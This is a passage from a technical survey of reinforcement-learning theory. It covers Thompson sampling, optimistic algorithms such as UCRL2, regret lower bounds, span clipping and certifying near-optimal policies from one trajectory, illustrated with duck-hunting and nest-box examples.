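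Where informative actions don't occur naturally, the learner can force them. In *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions in Markov Decision Process*, Li and Laber (2019) choose a random action with probability δ_t and otherwise use Thompson sampling. Their convergence result for the whole transition law requires every pair of state and action to recur. With this forced exploration, the number of suboptimal actions grows slightly faster than the sum of the δ_t. With two nest boxes and δ_t = 1/√t, the agency makes about 200 random choices in 10,000 years. About 100 of them go to the worse box, and the error in the estimate of that box's success rate falls only as t^(−1/4). To get the 1/√t rate for a box it otherwise never uses, the agency would have to experiment in a fixed share of all years, and its regret would grow in proportion to time.

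Ties between actions cause a different problem. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, simulated 10,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, with two equally good actions. The share of steps given to one action varied across runs almost uniformly between 0 and 1. The usual confidence intervals then contain the true mean less often than they should. Hu and colleagues assume that the covariance Ω converges to a fixed value, which is impossible in this case too. For up to two tied best actions, Halder and colleagues restore normality by multiplying the variance of the draws by a slowly growing factor. This increases the regret bound by at most about the same factor.

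Exact Bayesian updating doesn't need a correction for actions the learner chose itself, because the rule that chose them doesn't depend on the unknown parameter. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) uses this fact to show when a normal distribution approximates the posterior in linear models. The approximation can fail if information about one combination of parameters grows exponentially faster than information about another. Thompson sampling comes close to this imbalance in a bandit problem, where in T rounds it observes the best action about T times and the others about log T times.

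### Wrong models and growing models

Hu and colleagues assume that some parameter value describes the system exactly. Suppose the agency, to use one fewer parameter, assumes that a closed season raises a low population with the same probability p that an open season lowers a high one. Both probabilities are 0.25 in the original duck example, but now let the true chance of recovery be 0.05.

Under the cautious policy, a drop takes four high years on average and a recovery takes 20 low years. That makes two changes of state in 24 years, so the estimate of p converges to 1/12, or 0.083. With γ = 0.9, the cautious policy is optimal in the agency's model for any p above 0.037. But in reality, always opening the season is better. Its value from a low start is 2, compared with 1.22 for the cautious policy. Thompson sampling doesn't correct this error, because its draws concentrate around 0.083 as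 the record grows. In other models, the best-fitting value may also depend on which policy collected the data.

A natural response is to let the model grow with the record. Hu and colleagues sketch an extension in which the model has k parameters at time t, and k increases. They require a smooth likelihood, an estimation error of order k^β/√t, and an approximation error that falls as k^(−ω), for some positive β and ω. The bound then contains terms of order

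(√r + k^β)/√t + k^(−ω)/√r + γ^r.

If β is 1/2 and ω is 1, choosing k near t^(1/3) roughly balances the errors, and the gap falls about as t^(−1/3). The model then has about three parameters after thirty years and ten after a thousand. This again assumes that the required estimation rate holds for data from actions the agency chose itself, which becomes harder to satisfy as the model gains parameters for situations the agency rarely sees. Li and Laber allow infinitely many parameters from the start, but they require recurrence, a limit on the complexity of the model class, and a prior that puts enough probability near the truth.

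### Waiting for a reference state

Gopalan and Mannor (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, bound the learner's suboptimal actions without assuming a convergence rate for the parameter. Their algorithm draws a new parameter only when the system returns to its starting state, and follows one policy until the next return. With high probability, it takes at most B + C log T suboptimal actions in T steps, where B and C depend on the problem.

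The argument depends on how quickly each wrong model loses posterior weight. In a typical record, this weight falls exponentially with the evidence against the model, and each policy produces evidence only from the states it visits. If data from the optimal policy distinguish a wrong model from the true one, the wrong model's weight soon becomes negligible. Otherwise, the learner keeps drawing the wrong model until its weight is about 1/T, after which further draws add little regret.

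In the nest box example, if the new boxes are better, using them quickly discredits the false model. If they are worse, with a success rate of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the optimal policy uses the old boxes, which provides no evidence against the false model. Each trial of the new boxes reduces the log odds of the false model by 0.34 on average, so the agency tries them about 20 times in a thousand years and about 41 times in a million.

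The theorem also requires a prior that gives enough probability to models near the true one, and a starting state that recurs under every policy the learner might draw. Starting with a high duck population doesn't meet the second condition. If the agency draws a u below 1/16, always opening the season looks best for the long-run average. The population then drops and never returns to the high state, so the agency never draws again and keeps the wrong policy. A low start would avoid this, because the population would return to its starting state every year under that policy.

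Hu and colleagues give three reasons for not using this algorithm. The states in their problem are continuous and may never recur, it may be unethical or impractical to keep a policy fixed for a long time while the evidence against it grows, and exact posterior draws may be hard to compute.

### Posterior sampling without resets

However, drawing a new parameter at every step can make exploration very slow. In the earlier chain with positions 0 to 20, suppose a learner assigns equal probability to position 20 holding a large reward or nothing. Moving forward is best if the reward is there, and returning to 0 is best if it isn't, but the learner can't find out which is true before reaching position 20. If it draws a new parameter at every step, it moves forward or returns to 0 with equal probability each time and needs about 2.1 million steps on average to reach position 20. If it keeps each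 draw for at least 20 steps, it gets there the first time it draws a parameter with the large reward.

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, keep each draw for an artificial episode that doesn't reset the system. An episode ends when it has lasted one step longer than the previous one, or when the number of visits to some pair of state and action has doubled since it began. This requires no reference state, and the learner needs to know neither T nor the bias span. The MDP only has to be weakly communicating, with a bias span of at most H for every model the prior allows. With S states and A actions, the expected regret is at most

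(H + 1) × √(2SAT log T) + 49HS × √(AT log(AT)).

The proof uses the fact that, at the start of each episode, the sampled model and the true one have the same distribution given the record, so their optimal gains agree on average. Regret then comes from changing policies, which adds at most about H per episode, and from errors in the sampled transition probabilities. Episode length is limited because it depends on what happens during the episode, which would upset the agreement between the gains. The previous episode's length is known in advance and provides an upper bound. An earlier proof for episodes based on doubling alone contained a mistake.

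In the duck example, the theorem allows at most 858 episodes in 10,000 years. The regret bound falls below one harvest a year only after about 1.2 million years, mainly because of its factor of 49.

Ouyang and colleagues average the regret over the prior, whereas Gopalan and Mannor bound it for one fixed system. As Belomestny and colleagues note, the average can be low even if the algorithm learns badly on some systems. If the prior gives the agency's system a probability of 1%, the regret on that system could be up to 100 times the average.

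*Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts the method to systems with infinitely many states, such as queues with no maximum length. Every episode there starts with all the queues empty, so the system again has to return to a reference state.

### The best possible rate with restarts

The theory is more complete for systems that restart. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gave an early regret bound for drawing one model per episode, but the bound grew too quickly with the number of states. Later proofs improved it under further assumptions, for example that the unknown probabilities in different states are independent under the prior.

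In September 2026, Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed these assumptions. For K episodes of h steps each, they proved that the expected regret of the unmodified algorithm is at most of order

√(SAh³K) + S²Ah²,

up to logarithmic factors, for any prior whatsoever. No algorithm can improve on the first term for every prior, again up to logarithmic factors, so the method is minimax optimal once K is large. The transition law may even differ from step to step within an episode, as it may from stage to stage in the clinical trial.

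The analysis was difficult because the sampled model determines both the transition probabilities and the future values that multiply the errors in those probabilities. Goo and Hong compare the sampled model and the true model separately with the observed frequencies, using each model's own values. The one remainder involves the difference between the two sets of values, and they show that it affects only the smaller term.

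The result doesn't apply to a single stream, because its regret counts losses from a fresh start in every episode. With one episode, the first term alone is √(SAh³), which is larger than h, the maximum possible loss in h steps. For the ducks, with ten-year episodes and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after more than a hundred restarts.

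## Regret when the system is never reset

In a single stream, regret usually compares the learner's total reward with T times the optimal gain. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, by Boone, breaks this regret into the costs of single decisions. The cost of taking action a in state s is the Bellman gap,

g + h(s) − r(s, a) − expected h(next state),

where g is the optimal gain and h the optimal bias. Up to a term no larger than the bias span, expected regret is the sum of these gaps.

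In the duck example, closing the season in a high year has a gap of 0.5. Opening it in a low year brings in 0.2 that year but gives up a one-in-four chance of a recovery worth two harvests, so the gap is 0.3. An agency that decides by coin toss makes each mistake in a quarter of all years, which is why it loses 0.2 a year.

This accounting works only if the total loss from each mistake is finite. In world B of the dam example, flooding the marsh adds 0.5 to regret in every later year, so regret grows in proportion to time after a single decision. Jaksch and colleagues therefore assume a finite diameter D. A bad experiment can still put the system in a poor state, but the learner can return in at most D steps on average.

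### Optimism with confidence sets

Kumar and Becker's bias towards promising models depends on a weight that the designer has to choose. UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, instead lets the amount of data determine how optimistic the learner should be. It improves on an earlier algorithm by Auer and Ortner, in *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning*, which required an ergodic system. UCRL2 works in episodes that don't reset anything:

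1. For each pair of state and action, it computes the average reward and the observed frequencies of next states.
2. It forms the set of all models close enough to these estimates. After N visits to a pair, the transition probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of √(14S ln(2At/δ)/N), where t is the current step.
3. It finds the model in this set with the highest optimal gain, and the best policy for that model.
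4. It follows this policy until some pair has had as many visits in the episode as in all earlier ones. Then it returns to step 1.

Suppose that after 10,000 years the agency has seen 2,500 low years with a closed season, and a quarter of them led to a recovery. With δ = 0.05, the permitted total difference is 0.39. Half of that can be added to the probability of the high state, so the most favourable model has a recovery chance of 0.445 instead of 0.25.

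Step 3 covers infinitely many models, but the computation is simple. For each pair, the algorithm moves as much probability as the set allows to the state with the highest current value and takes it from the states with the lowest values. It then updates the values and repeats.

Step 4 keeps policy changes rare. In the duck example, there would be at most 57 episodes in 10,000 years. Each change can increase regret by up to D. A learner that reconsidered its policy at every step might set out for a distant state and turn back before reaching it, as in the chain with positions 0 to 20.

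During each stretch of time under an optimistic policy, the learner either collects high reward or learns something about the true model. As long as the true model is in the set of plausible models, the optimistic gain is at least the true optimum, apart from a small computing error. A policy that achieves this gain has no regret. If it achieves less, the optimistic model is wrong about state-action pairs that the policy keeps visiting, and the data from those visits shrink the set.

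The loss per step is roughly the permitted error in the transition probabilities times the span of values in the optimistic model. That span is at most D, because a learner in the worst state could first travel to the best one and miss at most D rewards on the way. The permitted error falls as √(S/N), and adding it up over all visits to the SA pairs gives a total of order √S × √(SAT). With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is therefore at most

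34 × DS × √(AT ln(T/δ)).

For the ducks, this falls below one harvest a year only after about 2.6 million years.

### A lower limit for every learner

Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat order √(DSAT) on every system. Their hard example consists of S/2 copies of a two-state system much like the ducks, with a poor state that yields 0 and a good state that yields 1. The system leaves either state with a small probability q, proportional to 1/D. In one copy, one action raises the chance of leaving the poor state to q + ε. The learner can move between copies, but it has to find the one slightly better action among a number of candidates proportional to SA.

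Distinguishing a probability of q from q + ε takes about q/ε² trials, so checking all candidates takes about SAq/ε² steps. Until then, the learner misses an improvement in gain of about ε/(4q). If ε is about √(SAq/T), the search lasts the whole stream, and the total loss is of order Tε/q = √(SAT/q). Since 1/q is of order D, this loss is of order √(DSAT).

With D = S = 10, A = 4 and T = 10^6, this expression is 20,000, or 0.02 per step, while UCRL2's expression DS√(AT) is 200,000. Both figures leave out constants. With its constant and logarithm, UCRL2's upper bound is 28 million, although regret over a million steps can't exceed a million. The lower bound's constant of 0.015 would reduce 20,000 to 300. The lower-bound theorem also requires at least ten actions and a larger diameter, so it doesn't cover this example, which only illustrates the scale.

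Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, raised the lower bound's constant from 0.015 to between 0.0152 and 0.0291, depending on the sizes of S, A, D and T. They warn against dividing 34 by any of these numbers. The 34 multiplies a different expression, which includes a logarithm, and its bound holds with high probability, whereas the lower bound concerns expected regret. When they ran an optimistic heuristic on their own hard examples, the guaranteed minimum regret was only 0.3% to 2.2% of the regret observed.

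### From the diameter to the bias span

The diameter can greatly overstate the difficulty of a problem. In the variant where habitat loss eventually ends the high state for good, the diameter is infinite. But if an open season still ends a high population with probability 1/4, starting with a high population is worth only 3.2 harvests more than starting with a low one, so the bias span is 3.2.

Like other optimistic algorithms, UCRL2 keeps trying to reach such transient states. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a small example in which UCRL2 alternates between two policies forever. Jaksch and colleagues point out that knowing an upper bound H on the bias span solves this problem, because the bound limits how much an unvisited state can be worth.

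Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL uses such a bound to replace D with H in UCRL2's rate, but nobody knows how to compute its policies efficiently. A later algorithm, SCAL, achieves the same rate and is computationally feasible. Both rates still exceed the lower bound, √(HSAT) in terms of the span, by a factor of √(HS).

Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, closed this gap up to logarithmic factors. If the learner knew the bias of every state, it would only need to estimate one number precisely for each state-action pair, the average bias of the next state, instead of S transition probabilities. Zhang and Ji estimate differences in bias from the order of events in the stream, which earlier methods ignored. Under an optimal policy, the reward collected on the way from one state to another, minus the optimal gain for each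 step, is on average equal to the difference in their biases. The cautious agency, for example, takes four years on average to go from high to low and earns 0.5 above the gain each year, which gives the correct difference of 2.

A learner's mistakes distort its estimates, but by at most its regret so far, which an earlier theorem bounds. However, Zhang and Ji's method requires knowing H and has no efficient implementation.

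Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, removed both restrictions. Their algorithm estimates a set of plausible biases from the stream and modifies UCRL2's planning step to keep the computed values in that set. It also uses the set to limit how much an error in the transition probabilities can raise those values. The algorithm does not need to be given a bound on the span because it caps the span at T^(1/5), which exceeds any fixed number once the stream is long enough.

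### Logarithmic regret on a fixed system

The lower bound of order √T uses a different hard system for each T, since the advantage ε of the best action shrinks as T grows. On a fixed system, regret can grow as slowly as log T.

Suppose the new nest boxes are better than the old ones by Δ harvests a year. The agency needs on the order of 1/Δ² trials to find out, and it loses Δ harvests each year it uses the worse boxes. With Δ = 0.2 the search is short. With Δ = 0.01 it takes about 10,000 years, and the agency can lose up to 100 harvests, which is √T for T = 10,000. If Δ is smaller still, the agency may never find out which boxes are better, but it loses less each year it uses the worse ones.

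Burnetas and Katehakis determined the best possible constant in front of log T for ergodic systems in 1997. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) describes Burnetas and Katehakis's algorithm, which achieves this constant. It computes an index for every available action and takes the action with the highest index. According to Jaksch and colleagues, the bound has a hidden additive term that grows exponentially with the number of states, so the logarithmic rate may take a very long time to appear.

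Boone and Maillard extended the lower bound to communicating systems. It applies to any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every system in the class. For the ducks, the constant is easy to work out if the agency knows the harvests but not the transition probabilities. Always opening the season would be optimal if a low population had more than a 0.15 chance of recovering under an open season, so the agency has to rule this out. If the chance were 0.15, the probability of seeing no recovery in n open seasons at a low population would be 0.85^n, which falls to 1/T after about 6.2 ln T such seasons. Each adds 0.3 to the regret, so the regret grows as about 1.85 ln T, or 25 harvests in a million years. The worst-case expression √(DSAT) gives 4,000 for the same period. UCRL2 also has a logarithmic bound, but its leading term for the ducks is about 490,000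 ln T.

In an ergodic system, the optimal policy visits every state without extra exploration. A communicating system may have several separate regions that are equally good, such as two distant lakes with the same long-run harvest. Boone and Maillard prove that a good learner must keep visiting all of them, more often than order log T, although the regret from travelling between them can grow more slowly than log T. They also show that computing the best constant is NP-hard in general and belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder still. Boone's algorithm still achieves this constant. A tiny change in the transition probabilities can make the constant jump, so the algorithm must use a smoothed version estimated from the data.

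### Burn-in and span clipping

A bound of the right order may still be useless for any realistic stream. Besides the optimal term √(HSAT), Boone and Zhang's bound contains

H × S^(5/2) × A^(3/2) × T^(9/20).

The optimal term outgrows this one only by a factor of T^(1/20). With a span of 10, ten states and four actions, T^(1/20) has to reach about 1,265, which takes about 10^62 steps. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, by Zamir, Zurek and Chen, calls the number of steps before a method reaches the optimal rate its burn-in cost. For the same example, the expressions give these values, without constants and logarithms:

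| Method | Needs a bound on the span | Efficient to compute | Burn-in, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ji | Yes | No | 6 × 10^16 |
| Boone and Zhang | No | Yes | 10^62 |
| Zamir and colleagues, known span | Yes | Yes | 4 × 10^4 |
| Zamir and colleagues, unknown span | No | Yes | 4 × 10^5 |

Zamir and colleagues get these figures from a fairly simple algorithm, FOCUS. It counts how often it has tried each state-action pair, and whenever one of these counts reaches a power of two, it recomputes all action values from the observed frequencies. It then adds a bonus to each action value, with larger bonuses for pairs it has rarely tried, and takes the action with the highest total. The discount factor is 1 − 1/T, so a reward at the end of the planned stream still counts for more than a third of its undiscounted value.

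The main technique is span clipping. If a state's value exceeds the lowest value by more than a cap H, the algorithm reduces it to the lowest value plus H. With a cap of 4, for instance, the agency can't estimate that a high population is worth 30 harvests more than a low one, so it won't close the season for decades trying to reach a high population. SCAL, an earlier algorithm, also used clipping, but with looser bonuses.

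FOCUS also repeats the value calculation until it converges. Earlier methods of this kind made one update per step, starting from the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). When γ = 1 − 1/T, that value is T, and the estimates would need about the whole stream to come down.

The bonus depends on how much the value of the next state varies. For a cap that is at least twice the bias span, the regret is at most of order

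√(SA × Var) + Γ × HSA,

up to logarithms. Var is the variance of the next state's value, added up over the steps the learner actually takes, and Γ is the largest number of next states that any pair can lead to. A single transition can have a variance of order H², which suggests a total of H²T, but Zamir and colleagues prove that the total is only of order HT once T is large. The reason is that the expected bias can rise by at most one reward per step, so the system needs about H steps to make up for a fall of size H before it can fall that far again. This brings the first term down to the optimal √(HSAT).

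In a deterministic system Var is zero and Γ is 1, so the regret hardly grows with time. Suppose the chain with positions 0 to 20 gives a reward of 1 for every step at position 20. Its span is 20, and HSA is 840 however long the stream is, whereas √(HSAT) is about 29,000 for a million steps. The refinement helps little in the duck example, because every year under the cautious policy adds about 0.75 to Var.

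If the learner doesn't know the span, Zamir and colleagues set the cap to √(T/(S³A)), which is about 16 for a million steps in the ten-state example. This cap exceeds any span once T is large enough, but it adds a term of order √(SAT), even in a deterministic system. They suggest first using a limited number of steps to estimate the diameter, which would remove this growth if the system is deterministic and communicating.

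For the ducks, the burn-in expression without a known span is only 64 years, but the constants make learning much slower than that suggests. In a thirty-year plan with δ = 0.05, the bonus for a state-action pair exceeds the cap until the pair has had about 340 visits, so the agency would mostly choose whichever action it had tried least often in the current state, and would do little better than if it tossed a coin.

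### What it costs not to know the span

Part of the difference between the last two rows of the table is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove this with a pair of two-state systems, which we can restate with ducks.

Hunting ducks on a marsh yields 0.5 a year. The agency can give up a year's harvest to try to lure the ducks to a lake, which works with probability 1/B. Hunting on the lake yields 1 a year. In world 1 the ducks stay on the lake once they are lured there, so the best gain is 1 and the bias span is B. In world 2 they fly back after one year, so the best policy is to keep hunting on the marsh, with a gain of 0.5 and a bias span of 0.5.

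The two worlds look identical until the agency has hunted on the lake. If it never gets there, it loses 0.5 a year in world 1. If it keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs B attempts on average and loses about B/2 in world 2. With B = 1,000, it loses about 500 harvests before learning that the marsh was best. An agency that knew the span was at most 1 could rule out world 1 at once, so it would never try to reach the lake.

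Suppose that an algorithm had a regret bound of order √(HSAT) + H^α × SA on every system, with α below 2, without knowing the span H. Let B be a large multiple of √T. In world 1 the bound is then of order T^(3/4) + T^(α/2), which is far below T/4 for a long stream, so the algorithm has to reach the lake. In world 2 the attempts add regret equal to a large multiple of √T, but the bound is only of order √T because the span is 0.5, so no algorithm can satisfy the bound in both worlds. The extra term in the regret must therefore grow at least as fast as H² when the span is unknown, as it does for FOCUS. When the span is known, the extra term for FOCUS grows only as H.

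This penalty for not knowing the span comes from having a single stream. With a generative model, the agency could directly sample what happens after a year on the lake. Zamir and colleagues report that the number of samples needed to find a good policy then depends on the span in the same way whether or not the learner knows it.

A learner's lack of prior knowledge can also change how fast regret grows. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies a learner that chooses among several Markov chains without seeing their states. Regret of order log T is possible if the learner knows a bound on the bias spans, but otherwise any learner that does well on all such problems must have regret that grows faster than log T.

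### Regret along the learner's own path

γ-regret, which judges each reward by what is possible from the learner's present state, needs no communicating assumption. Liu and Su introduced it in 2021, and He and colleagues reached the best possible rate in the same year, √(SAT/(1 − γ)) up to logarithms, under a slightly different definition.

Jaksch and colleagues point out that with γ = 0, any policy that maximises the immediate reward has zero regret of this kind, even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards. An agency that always opens the season would then have zero regret, since it takes 1 in every high year and 0.2 in every low one. Yet its long-run harvest is 0.2, instead of a possible 0.5. Its regret remains zero for any γ up to 4/7, because always opening the season is then optimal for discounted rewards. Jaksch and colleagues also find it odd to discount future rewards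 and then add up the regret of all steps with equal weight.

When γ is close to 1 and the system is weakly communicating, the two kinds of regret nearly agree. Zamir and colleagues prove that ordinary regret is at most γ-regret plus

(1 − γ) × (span of the discounted values) × T.

The span of the discounted values is at most twice the bias span, so the additional term is at most 4 for the ducks when γ = 1 − 1/T. FOCUS derives its bounds on ordinary regret this way.

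The dam example shows why this step needs the assumption. In world B, the marsh has a discounted value of 0.5/(1 − γ) and the reservoir has a value of zero, so the additional term is 0.5T for every γ. This term is the lasting loss from a flood, 0.5 a year, which γ-regret leaves out.

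## Certifying a near-optimal policy from one trajectory

The agency may want to stop experimenting and write down a single hunting rule, with a guarantee that its long-run harvest is within ε of the best possible. A low-regret learner doesn't provide this. Its regret bound depends on quantities the agency doesn't know, such as the diameter, so the agency can't use the bound to decide when to stop. The bound also covers the harvests from a series of policies and doesn't single out one of them. As the earlier example with a 1/1000 chance of decline showed, a policy can have low regret for a century and still have a poor gain.

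Low regret also slows the collection of evidence. By the earlier calculation, an agency with the lowest possible regret takes a million years to collect about 85 open seasons on a low population. An agency willing to lose harvests in the meantime can collect the same evidence in 85 consecutive years, with the same total loss.

### Information and travel

In *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes*, Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere (2021) give the example of robot prototypes in a factory, where losses during training don't matter and deliberately getting into difficulty can speed up learning. They ask how many steps a learner needs on average to identify, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the highest discounted value. Their lower bound on this number combines two kinds of constraints.

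The first kind concerns information. For every rival model in which a different policy is optimal, the visits to all pairs of state and action must satisfy

sum of (expected visits to the pair) × (information per visit) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ).

The information per visit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true model and the rival, which measures how much their predictions of what happens next differ. The right-hand side is close to log(1/δ) when δ is small. For the ducks with γ = 0.9, one rival has a recovery chance of 0.09 in a closed season instead of the true 0.25, just low enough to make always opening the season optimal. With δ = 0.05, the agency needs at least 24 closed seasons on a low population, on average, to reject this rival.

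The second kind concerns travel between states. The number of times the system enters a state can differ from the number of times it leaves by at most one. The duck population leaves the high state only after open seasons and returns only after closed seasons in low years, each with probability 1/4. The expected numbers of these seasons can therefore differ by at most four. To get 24 closed seasons on a low population, the agency has to go through at least 20 open seasons on a high one, on average, whereas a learner with a generative model could request just the 24.

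The smallest total that satisfies both kinds of constraints is the lower bound. It is hard to compute, so Al Marjani and colleagues base their algorithm, MDP-NaS ("navigate and stop"), on an upper estimate of it that is simpler to compute. At each step, the algorithm estimates the model and computes the mix of visits that would be most informative if the estimate were right. For every mix that satisfies the travel constraints, there is a policy that produces it in the long run, so the algorithm follows the average of the policies it has computed so far, with some random actions added. It stops when the record is sufficiently more probable under the estimated model than under any model with a different optimal policy. As δ goes to zero, the expected number of steps is at most twice the upper estimate times log(1/δ).

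The probability of acting at random has to decrease very slowly. In the chain with positions 0 to 20, a learner that wrongly thinks returning to 0 is best reaches position 20 only after 20 random forward moves in a row. If it acts at random with probability t^(−a) at step t, with a above 1/20, it may reach position 20 only finitely often and never correct its mistake. The theorem's exponent for this chain is 1/42, so the learner still has a 72% chance of acting at random at step one million.

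The guarantee also covers only communicating systems with a unique optimal policy, and its rate holds only as δ approaches zero. A learner that has to find the exact optimum may also spend most of its time on differences that hardly matter, such as whether the new nest boxes are better than the old ones by 0.001 harvests a year. Al Marjani and colleagues consider ε-optimal policies more useful in practice and leave them to future work.

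### Why the learner can't rely on the bias span

The amount of data needed for an ε-optimal policy depends on how much small errors in the transition probabilities can change the gain, which the bias span H limits. A learner that knows H and has a generative model can choose a discount factor γ with 1 − γ of order ε/H and solve the discounted problem. Tuynman and colleagues asked whether a learner could first estimate H from data, and proved that no fixed number of samples is always enough to do so.

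In a simplified version of their example, ducks live on either a marsh or a lake. Hunting yields 0.5 a year on the marsh and an average of R a year on the lake. The agency can drive the ducks from the lake to the marsh in a year, but luring them back takes an average of 100 years, without any harvest. The marsh is better if R is 0.499, which gives a bias span of 0.5, while the lake is better if R is 0.501, which gives a span of about 50. If each year on the lake yields either a full harvest or nothing, the agency needs hundreds of thousands of observations to distinguish these cases, and the number grows without limit as R approaches 0.5.

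But the agency loses only 0.001 harvests a year if it confuses the two cases, so a learner with a generative model can find a good policy without knowing the span.

Learning from a single stream is harder, even for a learner that knows the span. In the lower-bound example of Tuynman and colleagues, the learner starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and it has a tiny probability of leaving that state. To return, the learner has to take S − 1 particular actions in the right order, and any wrong action sends it back to the beginning of the sequence. The span is at most S because the correct sequence takes only S − 1 steps. But a near-optimal policy has to include this sequence, and the learner can't start looking for it until after first leaving the starting state.

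Every learner therefore needs on the order of A^(S − 1)/ε steps on at least one such system. With 20 states, four actions and ε = 0.05, it needs more than 40 billion steps on average. The corresponding expression with a generative model, SAH/ε², is 640,000, before constants and logarithms. So no single-stream learner can have a bound polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε. A bound in terms of the diameter is still possible, because the diameter of this system is itself about 3 × 10^11.

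### Estimating the diameter first

Unlike the bias span, the diameter depends only on the transition probabilities and doesn't jump when a reward changes slightly. Tuynman and colleagues use it in Online-DFE (for "diameter-free exploration"), which needs no prior knowledge of a communicating system except its rewards:

1. It estimates the diameter by computing the fastest routes between states in the most favourable plausible model. With high probability, the estimate D̂ is between D and 4D.
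2. It collects a number of next states proportional to D̂/ε² for every pair, steering towards pairs that still lack samples.
3. It replaces the transition probabilities with the observed frequencies, adds a little random noise to the rewards, and returns the best policy for γ = 1 − ε/(12D̂).

Up to constants and logarithms, this takes

SAD²/ε² + S²AD³

steps. One factor of D in the first term comes from the number of samples per pair, and the other from travel, since each sample may take up to about D steps to reach. Consider a system with S = 10, A = 4, D = 20 and a bias span of 5, and let ε be 0.05. The first term is then 6.4 million and the second, a start-up cost, 3.2 million. Tuynman and colleagues left open whether a single-stream learner could get by with SAD/ε², which is 320,000 here.

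### Bracketing the gain

Online-DFE fixes the number of samples once it has estimated the diameter, although the data may settle the question much sooner. Tuynman and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that takes advantage of this. It starts with any guess b for the biases and computes, for each state s,

the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + expected b(next state) − b(s)].

The lowest of these numbers is a lower bound on the gain of the policy that picks the maximising actions, and the highest is an upper bound on the optimal gain. For the ducks, if the guess is 1 for a high population and 0 for a low one, the numbers are 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75 for the high state and 0.25 for the low state. The optimal gain is therefore at most 0.75, and the cautious policy has a gain of at least 0.25. With the correct difference of 2 between the two states, both numbers are 0.5, so the bounds are equal.

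A learner doesn't know the expected values, so it uses the lowest and highest values consistent with its data. The rule is valid no matter how the learner chose its actions and its guess b. Suppose the agency has tossed a coin for 10,000 years, the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, and δ is 0.05. With a guess of 2 and 0, the bracket runs from 0.41 to 0.59. Narrowing it to a width of 0.05 would take about 150,000 years.

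Half of those years would be unnecessary. Closing the season on a high population needs no samples, because the bracketed expression would be 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 even if the population were certain to stay high. About fifty samples are enough to rule out opening the season on a low population. Only the two actions of the cautious policy need many samples, about 38,000 each, and the travel constraint makes them equally frequent anyway. An agency that allocated its years this way would need about 77,000 of them.

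Tuynman and colleagues analysed the rule's stopping time only for uniform sampling with a generative model, and their bound contains a system-dependent constant that may be large. They suggested that a learner could choose actions to narrow the bracket faster, but did not analyse such a method.

### Certification under a fixed behaviour policy

Lee and colleagues (June 2026) avoid the steering problem by letting a fixed behaviour policy choose all actions. This policy must give every action a positive probability in every state. Their main algorithm, SAVIC, covers weakly communicating systems and has three stages.

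The algorithm first finds the recurrent states. It lets the system run long enough to leave any transient states, then lists the states that occur during a second period. In the variant where habitat loss eventually ends the high state permanently, the list would contain only the low state. The algorithm can then ignore pairs for which the record will never contain enough data.

In the second stage, it estimates action values for the listed states by anchored value iteration. Round k computes

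Q_k = 2/(k + 2) × Q_0 + k/(k + 2) × (reward + expected highest Q_(k−1) at the next state).

The pull towards the starting estimate Q_0 weakens each round, whereas in the version of fitted Q-iteration described earlier it can be constant. With exact expectations, the shortfall in gain after k rounds is at most 4/(k + 1) times the span of the difference between Q_0 and the optimal action values. For the ducks, this span is 2.3 when Q_0 is zero, so the shortfall is at most 0.05 after 183 rounds.

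The algorithm has to estimate the expectations from the recorded next states, which are independent draws at repeated visits. In each round, it estimates only the change in the expectation since the previous round and adds it to a running total. The number of new draws per pair is proportional to the square of the largest difference between these changes, so later rounds need far fewer draws once the values settle.

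In the third stage, the algorithm turns the action values into a policy for all states. In the listed states, the policy usually takes the best action but gives every other action a small probability. In all other states, it picks actions uniformly at random. The small probabilities keep the listed states connected, so from any start the system eventually keeps visiting all of them. They reduce the gain by at most their size times the largest action value.

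With high probability, the resulting policy is ε-optimal from every starting state after

t_hit + t_cov × q/ε + q²/(d_min × ε²)

steps, up to constants and logarithms. Here q is the span of the optimal action values, t_hit the expected time to reach the recurrent states, t_cov the expected time to visit all recurrent pairs of state and action, and d_min the smallest visit frequency among these pairs. Halving ε multiplies the last term by four. In Lee and Ryu's earlier analysis of fitted Q-iteration on a single trajectory, the data requirement grew as ε^(−8), so halving ε multiplied it by 256.

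The other quantities depend on the behaviour policy. For the coin-tossing agency, d_min is 1/4 and, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the last term is about 8,500 years for ε = 0.05. In the chain with positions 0 to 20, coin tosses make d_min tiny, as they did for Q-learning. SAVIC can't switch to a better behaviour policy.

SAVIC also requires the values of t_hit, t_cov, d_min and q to set its parameters. A second version, SAVIC+, requires none of these values but works only in a communicating system. Every state is then recurrent under the behaviour policy, so the algorithm skips the first and third stages and samples until every pair has enough successors. It doubles the number of rounds until the estimated gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation is small enough. Its bound is the same as SAVIC's, but without t_hit. In a system with transient states, the sampling step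 might never end, because the trajectory may never return to a state that still needs samples.

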